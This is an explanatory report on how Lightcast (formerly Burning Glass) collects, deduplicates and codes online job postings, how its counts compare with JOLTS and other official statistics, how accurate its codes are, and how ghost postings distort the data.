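# Lightcast and Burning Glass job-posting data: how the data are collected and how reliable they are

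## How Lightcast turns online advertisements into data

Lightcast is a company that copies job advertisements from websites, removes duplicates so that each advertisement counts once however many sites carry it, and codes the rest by occupation, employer, industry, place, skills and dozens of other features. It sells the resulting dataset of online advertisements, which it calls job postings. Researchers value the data for their speed and detail. Most new postings enter the dataset within days, along with the skills the employer asked for, while government surveys appear after a delay and often group jobs into broad occupations.

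Economists, governments and writers on AI use Lightcast's data. *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve System paper, compared Lightcast postings with a Census Bureau business survey and found no evidence that firms or industries with more AI adoption had cut their postings. Missouri's state government uses the data for a monthly dashboard, MERIC's *Online Job Postings*. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses Lightcast's occupation categories to compare AI-related jobs across countries. Its research manager, Nestor Maslej, called the categories "essential" to that work in a Lightcast announcement. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, has worked with Lightcast since 2019 on Help Wanted OnLine (HWOL), a long-running series on online job advertising.

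By Lightcast's own account, the firm began in 1999 as Burning Glass Technologies and merged in 2021 with Emsi, another labour-market data company. Emsi Burning Glass was renamed Lightcast on 27 June 2022, which Lightcast's *Analyst Platform Changelog* records as "New name. Same data." Studies of Burning Glass and Lightcast data use the same continuing data source, though the merger combined two firms' databases and the coding has changed many times since. The US postings begin in 2007, but 2008 and 2009 are missing, as Lancaster, Mahoney-Nair and Ratcliff (2019) note in *Review of Burning Glass Job-ad Data*, a University of Virginia assessment. This leaves 2007 as the only baseline from before the worst of the Great Recession.

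### Postings and vacancies

A vacancy is a job that an employer is trying to fill, whether or not the employer advertises it. US official statistics call this a "job opening" and measure it with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 21,000 public and private establishments, in all industries except agriculture, how many openings, hires and separations they had. The BLS counts a job as open if, on the last business day of the month, a specific position exists with work available, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Under its guidance to employers, a job that is "always open" counts if the employer is really recruiting for it, but a job starting in three months does not.

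A posting does not have to meet these conditions. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* states that postings are "not necessarily the same as job vacancies" and describes them as a measure of "recruitment marketing". Postings and vacancies are correlated, but imperfectly. An employer who hires through a friend's recommendation has a vacancy but no posting. One who places a single advertisement for ten drivers has ten vacancies but one posting, though Lightcast records the number of openings in a separate field when the advertisement gives it. A school that advertises in March for a teacher to start in September adds to the postings but not to JOLTS, and some advertisements do not correspond to any actual job.

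### From advertisement to posting

Lightcast collects job advertisements with spiders, programs that visit a website and copy its contents. If a hospital advertises for a nurse on its own website and two job boards carry the same advertisement, the spiders collect all three copies. Lightcast's staff write and test a separate spider for each site, and the spiders return most often to the sites where jobs change fastest. Advertisements from sites on a daily schedule reach the published data within 36 hours. Others arrive up to 14 days late, so the count for the most recent fortnight tends to rise a little after Lightcast first publishes it.

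The number of sources has grown, although the published totals are hard to compare. Burning Glass visited 32,000 sites in 2013 and about 50,000 in 2019, according to Lancaster and colleagues. Lightcast now reports over 220,000 "current and historical" sources, which must include sites that its spiders no longer visit. Its documentation page *Job Postings* gives a figure of 65,000. None of these totals is a good guide to coverage. Şahin and colleagues (2014), whom Lancaster and colleagues cite, reported that about 60% of online vacancies appeared on five job boards, so one large board can matter more than thousands of small ones. Outsiders cannot check the coverage site by site, because Burning Glass kept its list of websites secret, along with its scraping and deduplication algorithms.

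Deduplication, the removal of copies, has two steps. Within one site, the spider skips any advertisement it has already collected. Across sites, Lightcast compares fields such as job title, company and location, and treats a match within 60 days of the original as a duplicate. The hospital's three advertisements become one posting, dated 1 March.

The two steps together remove up to 80% of all advertisements. Lightcast explains in its overview of the data that its sources include aggregators, which republish advertisements from other sites. This helps explain the high figure. Removing such a large share also makes the number of postings sensitive to small changes in that share. At 80%, one posting remains for every five advertisements collected. If the share removed fell to 79%, the number of postings would rise by 5% even if hiring did not change.

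Lightcast illustrates its 60-day window with an example in which Google advertises for a marketing specialist on 1 March and then places the same advertisement on a different site every day for a year. The first advertisement becomes a posting, and Lightcast treats copies from the next 60 days as duplicates. The copy of 1 May falls outside the window and starts a second posting. By the same rule, new postings begin on 1 July, 31 August, 31 October and 31 December, so one job produces six postings. The total is six only if each window runs from the advertisement that started the posting. If every copy restarted the window, the job would count once.

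Lightcast can count a job more than once if it is slow to fill. Lancaster and colleagues summarise a study of physician assistants in which Morgan and colleagues (2017) searched 40 postings by hand and found three duplicates, two of them for a job that had stayed online for over two months. Lightcast may also count several jobs as one posting, for example when a hospital places five advertisements for five nurses with the same title in the same city.

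Lightcast then discards outliers, usually around 1% of the data each month. These include pyramid schemes, jobs that require the worker to invest money, sexually explicit or discriminatory advertisements, and spam, which is a problem in gig work, trucking and other fields. Lightcast does not smooth the counts.

Lightcast treats a posting as active until it finds that the page has gone or contains a phrase such as "This job is no longer active". If several sites carry the advertisement, the posting stays active until every copy has expired. All postings expire after 120 days at most. If a hospital hires a nurse in three weeks and takes down its own page, a forgotten copy on a job board can keep the posting active until the 120-day limit. A job that takes six months to fill stops being counted as active after 120 days, unless a new advertisement starts a new posting.

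Lightcast uses these dates to produce two monthly counts. "Newly posted" covers postings that first appeared in the month, and "active" covers all postings live at any time in it. The nurse's job is newly posted only in March, but active in every month the posting is live. Neither count matches the timing of JOLTS, which counts openings on the last business day of the month. If an employer advertises a job on 3 March and fills it on 20 March, Lightcast includes the posting in both of its March counts, but JOLTS does not count it as an opening.

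### How Lightcast codes a posting

Lightcast extracts up to 70 fields from each posting. To code the occupation, it first applies hand-written rules that assign the posting to a "specialized occupation", the finest level of its own four-level classification, the Lightcast Occupation Taxonomy. If no rule matches, a machine-learning model assigns the occupation. Lightcast's *Occupations Classification Methodology* lists the inputs as the job title, the description, and the country and language of origin, after the removal of common words, company boilerplate and text about benefits. Another set of rules translates the result into official codes such as SOC, the standard US classification of occupations, so an error at either step can affect the SOC code. Lightcast says its coding to its own taxonomy is close to 90% accurate, which can be compared with outside checks of single postings.

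Lightcast assigns each posting an industry based on the employer rather than the job. It cleans the company name, strips endings such as "LLC", matches the name to a known company and generally assigns a subsidiary to its parent, so that "Walmart Canada" becomes Walmart. Each company has one code from NAICS, the standard US classification of industries, for its main industry, and all its postings receive that code. A warehouse job at a large retailer will therefore usually count as retail, and a conglomerate's postings will all fall in one industry. When an advertisement does not name the employer, as is common with staffing companies, this method cannot identify the industry of the actual workplace.

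Lightcast tags each posting with skills from a taxonomy that it revises as new terms come into use. A tag means that the employer mentioned the skill in the advertisement, so skills that employers take for granted and leave out get no tag.

Some gaps Lightcast fills with defaults, and these shape the results:

| Field | Rule where the advertisement is silent or gives several answers |
|---|---|
| Hours | Full-time |
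| Contract | Permanent |
| Location | First city only |
| Education | "Unspecified" if silent; every level if there are several |
| Salary | Blank; Lightcast ignores a job board's estimates |

The first two rules bias the data in a known direction. Lightcast counts postings that don't mention hours as full-time, so the full-time share may include jobs that aren't full-time. The education field avoids this problem by putting postings that don't mention education in a separate category.

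Lightcast assigns each advertisement to one place, even if the advertisement lists several. In its own example, Lightcast assigns an advertisement for drivers in London, Logan and Mount Gilead, all in Ohio, only to London. It then sends that place name to Google's geocoding service and derives the city, county and state from the coordinates. Most employers name a major city instead of a neighbourhood or suburb, so county-level counts are likely to overstate advertisements for jobs in city centres.

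### Recoding, revisions and faults

Every four weeks Lightcast recodes all its raw postings, old and new, with its latest classifiers, removes duplicates and publishes the result. When it created the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, it tagged that skill throughout its historical postings. Lancaster and colleagues describe Burning Glass already applying improvements to its algorithms retroactively before the Lightcast name was adopted.

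This applies one set of rules to all years, so a change of classifier does not by itself create a jump in a series. The drawback is that the same query can give different answers in different vintages, or dated versions, of the dataset. Two researchers who count postings for nurses in 2019 may both be right and still disagree if one extracted the data in 2022 and the other in 2026. To make a result reproducible, a researcher has to keep the extracted data.

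Recoding can relabel an advertisement from 2012, but it cannot recover one from a site that no spider visited that year. Changes in coverage therefore remain in the series as sudden shifts in level. The main documented changes to the US data since 2023 are recorded mostly in the *Analyst Platform Changelog* and in Lightcast's *HWOL Changelog*, which covers the data it prepares for the Conference Board.

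| Date | Change or fault | Effect on US data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ransomware attack | Interruption in the processing of new postings |
| May 2023 | Restatement of the postings feed; repair of a deduplication fault in the April HWOL update | Lower totals for March and April 2023 |
| June 2023 | Correction of a coding error in the definition of active postings | Revised active counts in HWOL from 2015 onwards |
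| November 2023 | New company names in deduplication | Yearly counts of new postings between 1.2% lower and 0.7% higher |
| November 2023 | Better matching of companies to industries | Industry codes added for nearly 10% of postings |
| April 2024 | New occupation classifier | Shifts between occupations |
| June 2025 | New and restored sources | More postings from June 2025, size not given |
| January 2026 | National postings with no state; better geocoding | About 5% more postings a month from January 2023 |
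| August 2026 | New occupation coding in four career areas | No notable change expected |
| October 2026 | Merger of over 1,000 skills into others | New skill labels throughout the history |

Spring 2023 is the least settled period in the data. In a final report to customers, Lightcast's chief executive, Kibarian (2023), wrote that an intruder entered a Boston data centre on 14 March, probably with stolen credentials, and deployed ransomware. Outside investigators found no evidence of stolen data, but the attack disrupted the processing of new postings, and Lightcast had to reprocess its job-posting data on new systems. The deduplication fault followed within weeks, and the error in active postings came after that.

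The deduplication change of November 2023 altered the counts for the same months again. Lightcast had built a better classifier for company names, so it could match more copies of an advertisement when the employer's name was spelled differently. It advised customers that "the trends remain constant", which is fair for whole years but less so for individual months. The change raised the count of new postings for April 2023 by 1.3% and lowered June's by 2.9%, which cuts June relative to April by about 4%. Lightcast acknowledged a shift in the trend of active postings between April and July. It also expected larger changes for registered nurses, truck drivers and single companies.

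In June 2025, the number of postings rose because Lightcast expanded its coverage. Lightcast's *Lighcast Postings (US)* lists the return of diversityjobs.com, which its spiders had stopped visiting, along with new specialist and state job boards, better copying from companies' own application systems, and improvements at existing sources such as Indeed. Customers had requested some of these additions. Anyone who compares the second half of 2025 with the first will therefore see more postings for reasons unrelated to employers.

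With the January 2026 release, Lightcast (2026) began to include US postings that it could not tie to a particular state. It projected that this would raise monthly posting counts by about 5%, starting from January 2023. A national series from the current vintage is therefore likely to step up between December 2022 and January 2023, within the period that many studies now examine. State totals also no longer add up to the national total. Lightcast's changelog, with entries up to 1 December 2026, lists no later change of comparable size to US posting volumes.

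Revisions outside the United States have been much larger. When Lightcast moved its global data to the 60-day window in October 2023, New Zealand lost 15% of its postings. Adding national-level postings in February 2025 raised Austria's count for 2021 by 63%, according to Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*. A revision in January 2026 added an estimated 30% to Belgium's postings for 2024 and 40% for 2025. It also added an estimated 8% to Spain's postings for 2024 and 20% for 2025, which raises the ratio of 2025 postings to 2024 postings by about 11%, although Lightcast described year-over-year trends as consistent after the revision.

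## Comparisons with official statistics

The number of postings Lightcast counts depends on its rules for collecting and deduplicating advertisements, so researchers have checked its data against government surveys. In the United States, the obvious comparison is with JOLTS, the only official source on job openings. JOLTS reports openings by industry and state but not by occupation or education. To check the data by occupation or education, researchers have to use employment surveys, which count employed people rather than vacancies.

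### Coverage ratios

A coverage ratio is the number of postings divided by the official number of vacancies. The best-known estimate comes from *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, by Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014) at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce. Burning Glass had 1.6 million new postings in June 2013, but JOLTS also includes openings left over from earlier months, so they estimated the total number of active postings. In Help Wanted OnLine, then a separate dataset, about 60% of active postings were new. They applied that ratio to Burning Glass, dividing 1.6 million by 0.6 to get about 2.7 million active postings. JOLTS had 3.9 million openings that month, so the coverage ratio was roughly 70%. They treated this as an upper bound and put the usual range at 60 to 70%.

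The result depends heavily on the ratio borrowed from HWOL. The same 1.6 million would have implied a coverage ratio of 82% if half of active postings had been new, and 59% if 70% had been new. HWOL was also an odd source for the ratio, since the Georgetown team reported that it had 28% more postings than JOLTS had openings, or nearly twice the coverage of Burning Glass. *Developing experimental estimates of regional skill demand* (Garasto, Djumalieva and colleagues, 2021) used better data for the same conversion, British job advertisements for which it was known how long individual ones had lasted.

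In a brief on how representative its data are, Burning Glass repeated the Georgetown calculation for 2016 and got 85%. Lightcast now states that its postings have averaged 99.1% of JOLTS openings since 2013. That period includes the dates of both earlier estimates, so the three figures cannot all describe the same data. Recoding and new sources may explain part of the rise. Lightcast does not say whether it counted newly posted or active postings, and that choice may explain more.

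The ratio of active postings to JOLTS openings would not be 100% even with perfect data, because the active count covers the whole month and JOLTS covers only the last business day. If employers advertise 7 million jobs in a month and fill 2 million of them before the last business day, the active count is 7 million, the JOLTS count is 5 million, and the ratio is 140%.

A ratio near 100% can also result from errors that cancel out. Suppose that employers advertise 70 of every 100 vacancies online, that these produce 84 postings because some jobs appear twice, and that another 16 postings have no vacancy behind them. The ratio is 100%, yet 30 vacancies are missing. Lightcast's *Exploring Job Posting Strategies by Industry*, which covers September 2016 to November 2019, reports both overcounting and undercounting. It describes nurses as "over-posted by about five times", while accommodation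 and food service had just over 1 million openings around May 2018 but fewer than 700,000 postings. The surplus nurse postings bring the overall total closer to the JOLTS figure, but the missing accommodation and food service vacancies remain uncounted.

A more direct test is to match postings to the employers that placed them. Michael Dalton of the BLS, Lisa Kahn and Andreas Mueller did this in *Do Online Job Postings Capture Job Vacancies?* (American Economic Association session, 2023), linking Burning Glass postings to JOLTS responses and to the register of employers that pay into unemployment insurance. The ratio of new postings to new openings rose from 22% in 2007 to 49% in 2020. Because this method compares new postings with new openings, it does not need HWOL's ratio.

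A single posting often represents several jobs, since establishments with at least one posting in a month had about 2.5 new openings on average. A ratio of 49% therefore does not mean that employers left half of all jobs unadvertised. The number of openings per posting also rose sharply with an establishment's growth, so postings are likely to understate demand most at the fastest-growing employers.

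### The mix of jobs

Many uses of the data depend less on the total number of postings than on whether they contain the right mix of jobs. Hershbein and Kahn made the comparison that later researchers most often cite alongside Georgetown's, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, a 2016 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018. Hershbein and Kahn wanted to know whether recessions speed up the replacement of routine work by machines and overseas labour. They needed data on the skills employers in each area asked for before and after the Great Recession, which government surveys do not record. Using postings from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, they found that skill requirements rose more in metropolitan areas that the recession had hit hard, and that the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015.

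A change in which employers advertised online could produce a similar pattern even if what employers wanted stayed the same, so the mix of postings mattered to the result. According to a summary by Lancaster and colleagues, Hershbein and Kahn found too many postings in health, finance and education compared with JOLTS, and too few in construction, government, and accommodation and food service, but most of the gaps were small. The gaps by occupation were much larger when they compared postings with the Current Population Survey, which interviews households, and the Occupational Employment Statistics (OES), which surveys employers. The share of computer and mathematical jobs was over four times as high in the postings as in either survey. Management, business and financial, and healthcare practitioner jobs were also over-represented, but by less.

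Job postings can match official statistics closely by industry but poorly by occupation, because most industries employ many kinds of worker. A hospital may advertise online for programmers but find its cleaners by word of mouth. The health industry's share of postings can then be about right even though programmers are overrepresented and cleaners underrepresented. The two comparisons also use different official figures, job openings for industries and employment for occupations.

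Other researchers compared the industries with JOLTS for different years, among them Mohnen, Berkes and Taska (2018), whose results Lancaster and colleagues also report.

| Comparison with JOLTS | Postings from | Too many postings | Too few postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnevale and colleagues | Second quarter of 2013 | Education, real estate, manufacturing | Government, construction |
| Hershbein and Kahn | 2007 and 2010–2015 | Health, finance, education | Construction, government, accommodation and food |
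| Mohnen and colleagues | 2010, 2013 and 2016 | Manufacturing, finance, education, health | Construction, government, accommodation and food |
| Burning Glass | June 2017 to June 2018 | Health | Construction |

Construction is under-represented in every row of the table. Among occupations, Lancaster and colleagues found that food preparation, cleaning, construction, production and transport jobs were under-represented whichever federal survey and years researchers used. The direction of the bias has therefore been fairly constant, but this does not show that its size has stayed the same.

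A stable bias distorts trends less than levels. Suppose computer jobs make up 3% of vacancies but 12% of postings, and that postings always overstate their share fourfold. If their true share rises to 3.75%, their share of postings rises to 15%. Postings overstate the level in both years but show the correct growth of 25%. If more restaurants and builders start to advertise online, however, the overstatement shrinks, and the share of computer postings can fall even though employers want as many programmers as before. Hershbein and Kahn compare metropolitan areas with one another, which gives some protection because a shift that affects all areas equally drops out.

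Even a stable bias gives the technology industry too much influence over the national trend in postings. In the same example, if demand for computer workers fell by 30% and nothing else changed, total postings would fall by 3.6% but total vacancies by only 0.9%.

#### Education

Carnevale and colleagues traced much of the bias to education. They estimated that 80 to 90% of openings for people with at least a bachelor's degree appeared online, compared with 40 to 60% for high-school graduates and 30 to 40% for people with some college or an associate's degree.

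The estimates are rough, and the researchers describe their method as "back-of-the-envelope". JOLTS does not record the education that a job requires, so they had no official number of graduate openings to divide by. About half of the postings did not mention education either. The researchers filled these gaps by combining the requirements in other postings for the same occupation and state with the education of people already working there. If 60% of the postings for an occupation lacked a requirement, existing workers' education determined 80% of the filled-in values. This assumes that employers want new hires with roughly the same education as their current workers. The low figure for "some college" may also be partly due to the wording of advertisements, since an employer may ask for a high-school diploma "or equivalent" and then list skills that call for further training. The large gap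 between graduates and everyone else fits the occupational evidence, but the ranking of the two lower groups is much less certain.

#### Regions and other countries

Postings match official figures better by place than by type of job. An OECD study by Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024), *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?*, compared Lightcast data with official vacancy data for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that the regional mix was considerably closer to the official one than the mix by occupation or industry. Burning Glass's own US brief reports a similar gap, with a correlation of 98% between states' shares of postings and of employment, against about 62% for occupations. Lightcast reports differences of under 5% from two official sources in each Australian region it studied, although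 one of those sources, the Internet Vacancy Index, is itself a count of online advertisements.

Much of the agreement between regions reflects their size. California has many jobs and many postings, which pushes the correlation up. Burning Glass also reports that each state's share of postings differed from its share of employment by less than two percentage points. But a state with 1% of national employment could have almost 3% of postings and still be within that limit. Burning Glass also found that most industries came within three points of JOLTS, but a small industry could be missing most of its postings and still be that close.

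The OECD's European benchmark, *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* (Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros, 2024), compared Lightcast data for ten countries with figures from statistical offices and labour agencies for 2019 to 2022. Many countries have no timely official figures on vacancies by region and occupation, so the official data available for comparison are often more limited than in the United States. In 2025, Lightcast made a large upward revision to its data for Austria, one of the ten countries, so the 2024 benchmark describes a version of the data that Lightcast no longer supplies.

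Analysts cannot assume that European job postings have the same biases as American ones. Healthcare is over-represented in US postings, but Eurostat cautions that European employers are less likely to advertise online for health workers and teachers, according to Eunews (2025). The bias for IT specialists may be in the same direction on both continents.

#### Weights

Weights can correct part of the occupational bias where it is known. The OECD paper *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis* (Cammeraat and Squicciarini, 2021) compares postings in six economies with employment by occupation for 2010 to 2019 and proposes weights to align them. In the simplest version, each posting's weight is its occupation's share of employment divided by the occupation's share of postings. If computer jobs' share of postings is four times their share of employment, each computer posting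 counts as a quarter of a posting. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) applies this idea by combining the share of postings that ask for AI skills within each occupation with the size of each occupation from labour force surveys.

Weighting postings to match employment by occupation makes them resemble the stock of employed people rather than the flow of vacancies. Restaurants replace their staff far more often than universities do, so waiters account for a larger share of vacancies than of employment. Weighting by occupation also does not correct bias within an occupation. If only large building firms advertise for bricklayers online, a higher weight on their postings gives those firms more influence without adding any information about small firms. The accuracy of the weights also depends on the accuracy of the occupation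 codes on individual postings.

Comparing postings with new job starts addresses the turnover problem more directly. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* reports such a comparison for 2025, in which Marissa Hashizume compared about 11.5 million expired postings with job changes in the Current Population Survey. The postings came from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a separate US dataset, so her results are not a test of Lightcast. In most of the 22 broad occupational groups, the shares of postings and job changes were within two percentage points of each other. Healthcare practitioners, however, made up 14% of postings and 5% of job changes, while construction workers made up 2% of postings and 6% of job changes. For computer and mathematical jobs the shares were 7% and 4%, a much smaller excess than Hershbein and Kahn found. The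 different benchmark and set of employers could both contribute to that. Still, the surplus of healthcare postings and the shortage of construction postings match the US results for Burning Glass closely enough to suggest that they come from how employers recruit, and not only from how one company collects advertisements.

### Trends over time

Carnevale and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.75 between monthly postings and JOLTS job openings from 2006 to 2013, which means the two series shared a little over half of their variation. The fit improved when they lagged the JOLTS series, but the two series began to diverge after 2011. Burning Glass's brief gives a higher correlation, 85%, over seven later years. Both series rose for most of that time as the economy recovered, and any two series that rise together will correlate strongly. Agreement in month-to-month changes would be better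 evidence, but Carnevale and colleagues found postings much more volatile than openings.

They blamed much of the volatility on changes in the number of websites the spiders visited and the number of advertisements each visit produced. Since 2010, 501 sources had supplied 91% of the postings, and the top 1,000 of roughly 15,000 sources had supplied nearly 95%. They proposed that Burning Glass keep two collections. One, for analysts who study trends, would cover a fixed basket of the top 500 or 1,000 sites at regular intervals, with the list reviewed once or twice a year. The other, for job seekers, would cover as many sites as possible. A fixed basket would have kept later additions, such as those of June 2025, out of the trend with little loss of coverage.

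Changes at large job sites can distort the trend in postings. In 2015 Craigslist did not charge for job advertisements in many places, but it then introduced a fee of $25, or $35 to $45 in larger metropolitan areas. Cajner and Ratner (2016), as summarised by Lancaster and colleagues, estimated that the increase cut the total number of HWOL postings by 12% and the number of new ones by 22%. Employers' interest in hiring had not fallen nearly that much. HWOL was still separate from Burning Glass at the time, so these percentages do not apply to Burning Glass data, but price changes at large job boards can affect any dataset that relies on a few of them.

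Over longer periods, the spread of online advertising is a bigger problem. Dalton and colleagues estimate that the ratio of postings to new openings more than doubled between 2007 and 2020. Postings would therefore have grown by about 6% a year even if the number of new openings had stayed the same. This makes a rise in raw postings over a decade weak evidence of rising demand, but it has much less effect on a comparison of two occupations over a year or two.

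The Help Wanted OnLine index is no longer an independent check on such trends, because Lightcast prepares the underlying data and the Conference Board has calibrated the index to JOLTS since 2020. If the index and JOLTS move together, the calibration is one reason. Lightcast's own postings have a milder version of this problem. Lightcast uses JOLTS to look for anomalies in its data, and if it corrects the faults it finds this way, those corrections partly explain any later agreement with JOLTS.

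JOLTS also measures openings imperfectly. It is a sample survey, it excludes openings for independent contractors, and it depends on employers to apply its definition of an opening consistently. Its count of openings also misses much hiring. Steven Davis and colleagues, cited in Work Shift's *Job postings aren't jobs*, found that establishments with no openings at the end of one month made over 40% of the next month's hires. Employ America's *A Vacant Metric* (2022) adds that differences in openings do not explain why some firms hire more than others. A gap between postings and JOLTS may therefore come from flaws in either source. The surplus of healthcare postings and the shortage of construction postings are better supported, because they also appear in comparisons with household surveys, which do not depend on employers' reports of their openings.

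## Errors in single records and advertisements with no job behind them

The total number of postings can match the number of job openings in JOLTS even if many postings have the wrong occupation code or advertise jobs that do not exist. To find such errors, researchers have to read the advertisements or find out whether the employer intended to hire.

### Checking the codes against the text

The most cited check of Burning Glass's coding comes from Carnevale and colleagues. Reviewers read the full text of a stratified random sample of advertisements and compared it with the fields the software had filled in. As part of a federally funded project on green jobs, seven states in a north-eastern research consortium each reviewed a random sample of their own advertisements, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

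| Field | Share coded correctly |
|---|---|
| State, city, job title, broad occupation, skills | Over 80% |
| Detailed occupation (six-digit SOC) | About 73% |
| Broad industry (two-digit NAICS) | 76% |
| Education, where the advertisement states it | 85% |

Accuracy fell considerably for detailed industries. It was lowest for advertisements from free sites and miscellaneous sources, where the software often failed to identify the employer and its industry. Some later summaries give lower figures than the original, such as Work Shift, which puts the accuracy of the most reliable fields at 70 to 80%.

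Errors accumulate when an analyst combines fields. If errors in detailed occupation and broad industry are independent, only about 55% of postings have both coded correctly. For education, missing requirements are a bigger problem than misread ones. Half of the advertisements stated a requirement and the software read 85% of those correctly, so only about 43% of all postings had a correct requirement taken from the text.

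An occupation's total can also be about right when many of its postings are misclassified. Suppose an occupation makes up 1% of postings and the software recognises 73% of them. If the software also gives that occupation's code to 0.3% of all other postings, the occupation's measured share is still about 1%, but almost 30% of the postings counted in it are for other occupations. The skills and salaries reported for the occupation then come partly from those other jobs.

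According to Lancaster and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues (2017) found that 23% of the postings coded as physician assistant jobs were for other jobs. Most of these misclassified postings contained the letters "PA", which stood for Pennsylvania or for "professional association", a type of legal entity. A map of demand would therefore probably have shown too many physician assistant jobs in Pennsylvania. Burning Glass later corrected the error in both past and new postings. Morgan and colleagues also found that the location field was very accurate, but that the experience field was reliable only for a few small whole numbers of years.

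Their hand search found three duplicates in 40 postings, a sample so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Lancaster and colleagues' own test of 63,610 Virginia postings from July 2017 gave a higher figure of 29%, but it counted postings as duplicates if they matched on just 13 fields. Those fields include no job title and nothing finer than a broad occupation group, so the test would count a hospital's ads for a nurse and a pharmacist in the same city on the same day as duplicates. When the Virginia team compared all 52 fields, they found no duplicates.

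*Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) repeats the 29% without this qualification and contrasts it with 6% for NLx. The 6% comes from a much stricter test that also compared full job descriptions, so the two figures are little help in judging which dataset has more duplicates.

#### Missing fields

Better software cannot recover details that an employer left out of an advertisement. Lancaster and colleagues found that 21% of the Virginia postings had no employer name, and they cite a national study by Azar and colleagues (2019) in which over a third of postings from 2010 to 2016 lacked one. They also summarise Rothwell (2014), who found a salary in only 7% of postings from early 2013 and an experience requirement in 52%.

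The gaps are also systematic. Hershbein and Hollenbeck (2015) found that employers were less likely to state an education requirement for occupations at either end of the educational range. An analyst who drops postings without a requirement therefore loses a larger share of postings for surgeons and cleaners than for office managers. Information on skills can also be sparse. Work Shift cites an analysis in which a typical advertisement had about 1,000 words, fewer than 200 of them arguably about skills.

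#### What has improved, and what outsiders can check

In April 2024, Lightcast reported that its old occupation classifier was over 80% accurate and its own taxonomy close to 90%. It then began to derive the official occupation codes from its own taxonomy, partly so that fewer postings would end up in "not elsewhere classified". Both figures are higher than the 73% of 2014, which suggests real progress, but Lightcast does not say how it drew its sample or how detailed a match had to be, and broad groups are much easier to get right.

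Meisenbacher and colleagues object that commercial vendors generally sell coded data without disclosing their methods or describing its accuracy. Work Shift similarly complained in 2026 that vendors do not publicise their error rates. Lightcast's two percentages partly address these complaints, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Meisenbacher and colleagues offer an alternative, the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit (JAAT), a set of open-source programs that extract tasks, skills, occupations, employers and wages. They have run it on more than 155 million NLx advertisements. Their published test results show how much an accuracy figure depends on the test. The program that picks out sentences about skills scored 98 out of 100 on validation data used in developing it, on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. The team then used three language models to classify 20,000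 sentences from other advertisements. The program's results matched those of all three models on 68% of the sentences and those of at least one on 81%.

JAAT's developers also tested four programs that assign occupations from job titles alone. On 65,645 titles with known codes, the programs chose the right detailed occupation only 30 to 49% of the time. Lightcast's classifier has an advantage because it also uses the job description. JAAT's results are easier to check because its method is open, but its coverage is narrower because NLx takes advertisements from employers and public job banks and leaves out commercial job boards.

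### Is there a job behind the advertisement?

A posting can be correct in every field and still not correspond to a job. A ghost posting is an advertisement for a job that the employer does not currently intend to fill, a definition close to the one in Grimm's (2025) *Columbia Law Review* essay. Employers may post such advertisements to build a pool of candidates for later or to look as if they are growing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025) adds that staffing agencies may invent jobs to show employers which candidates the agencies could recruit.

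Employers can also post some extra advertisements at no added cost. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, cites Allison Giddens, who owns a firm that makes aircraft parts. The recruitment site ZipRecruiter charged her $400 a month for three listings when she needed to hire only one person, so she could post two more advertisements without paying more.

Ghost postings are easy to confuse with other mismatches between advertisements and jobs, which affect the data differently:

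| Situation | Is there a vacancy? | Effect of Lightcast's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The employer does not intend to hire | No | None, unless the filter recognises spam or a scam |
| A standing advertisement collects applicants | Not yet | Expires after 120 days, but a new copy can start a new posting |
| The employer has already chosen a candidate | A job exists, but outsiders have little chance | None |
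| The advertisement stays up after the hire | No longer | Expires when every copy goes, or after 120 days |
| One advertisement covers several jobs | Yes, more than one | One posting, with the number of openings if stated |

Lightcast's rules use the text of an advertisement and the state of its web page, and an employer's intentions can't be determined from either. A hospital that needs a nurse next week and one that is collecting names for next year can publish the same advertisement. The spam filter removes only about 1% of the data each month, far less than even the lower estimates of ghost postings.

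### Estimates of ghost postings

No official statistics on ghost postings exist. Most estimates come from companies that sell hiring services or business loans. The estimates count different things, and the Congressional Research Service found their quality hard to assess because the companies disclose varying amounts about their methods.

Employer surveys produce the highest numbers. ABA Journal's *Help Wanted* reports that in Clarify Capital's 2025 survey, one in three employers had postings active for more than 30 days, and one in four did not plan to fill the job for at least three months. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the career site Resume Builder, which found that 40% of employers had advertised at least one role within a year that they did not intend to fill. *Looking for work is a struggle* (Burleigh, 2024) reports that 81% of recruiters told another career site, MyPerfectResume,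 in 2024 that their employer advertised positions that did not exist or were already filled.

These figures are shares of employers or recruiters, not of advertisements. If 100 employers each place 50 advertisements a year, and 40 of those employers include one ghost posting among their 50, then 40% of employers have placed a ghost posting but only 0.8% of advertisements are ghost postings.

*Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* (2026), by the business lender Clarify Capital, flags advertisements that have been live for at least 30 days. About one in seven of the 176,268 listings the company collected from the job site Indeed in February 2026 met this test. Many advertisements for real jobs would also be flagged, since Carnevale and colleagues give 60 days as a widely cited average time to fill a vacancy. Collecting listings at a single point in time also over-represents long-lived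 ones. A listing that stays up for 60 days is more than eight times as likely to be online on a given day as one that stays up for seven days.

Recruiting platforms have better evidence because they can see some of what happens after an employer advertises. The hiring platform Greenhouse analysed a year of its clients' postings and hiring practices and classed about one in five postings as ghosts, according to The Independent's *The rise of 'ghost jobs'*. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the analytics firm Revelio Labs, said in an interview that Ng cites that the share of postings that did not result in a hire rose from one in five in 2018 to one in two in 2024.

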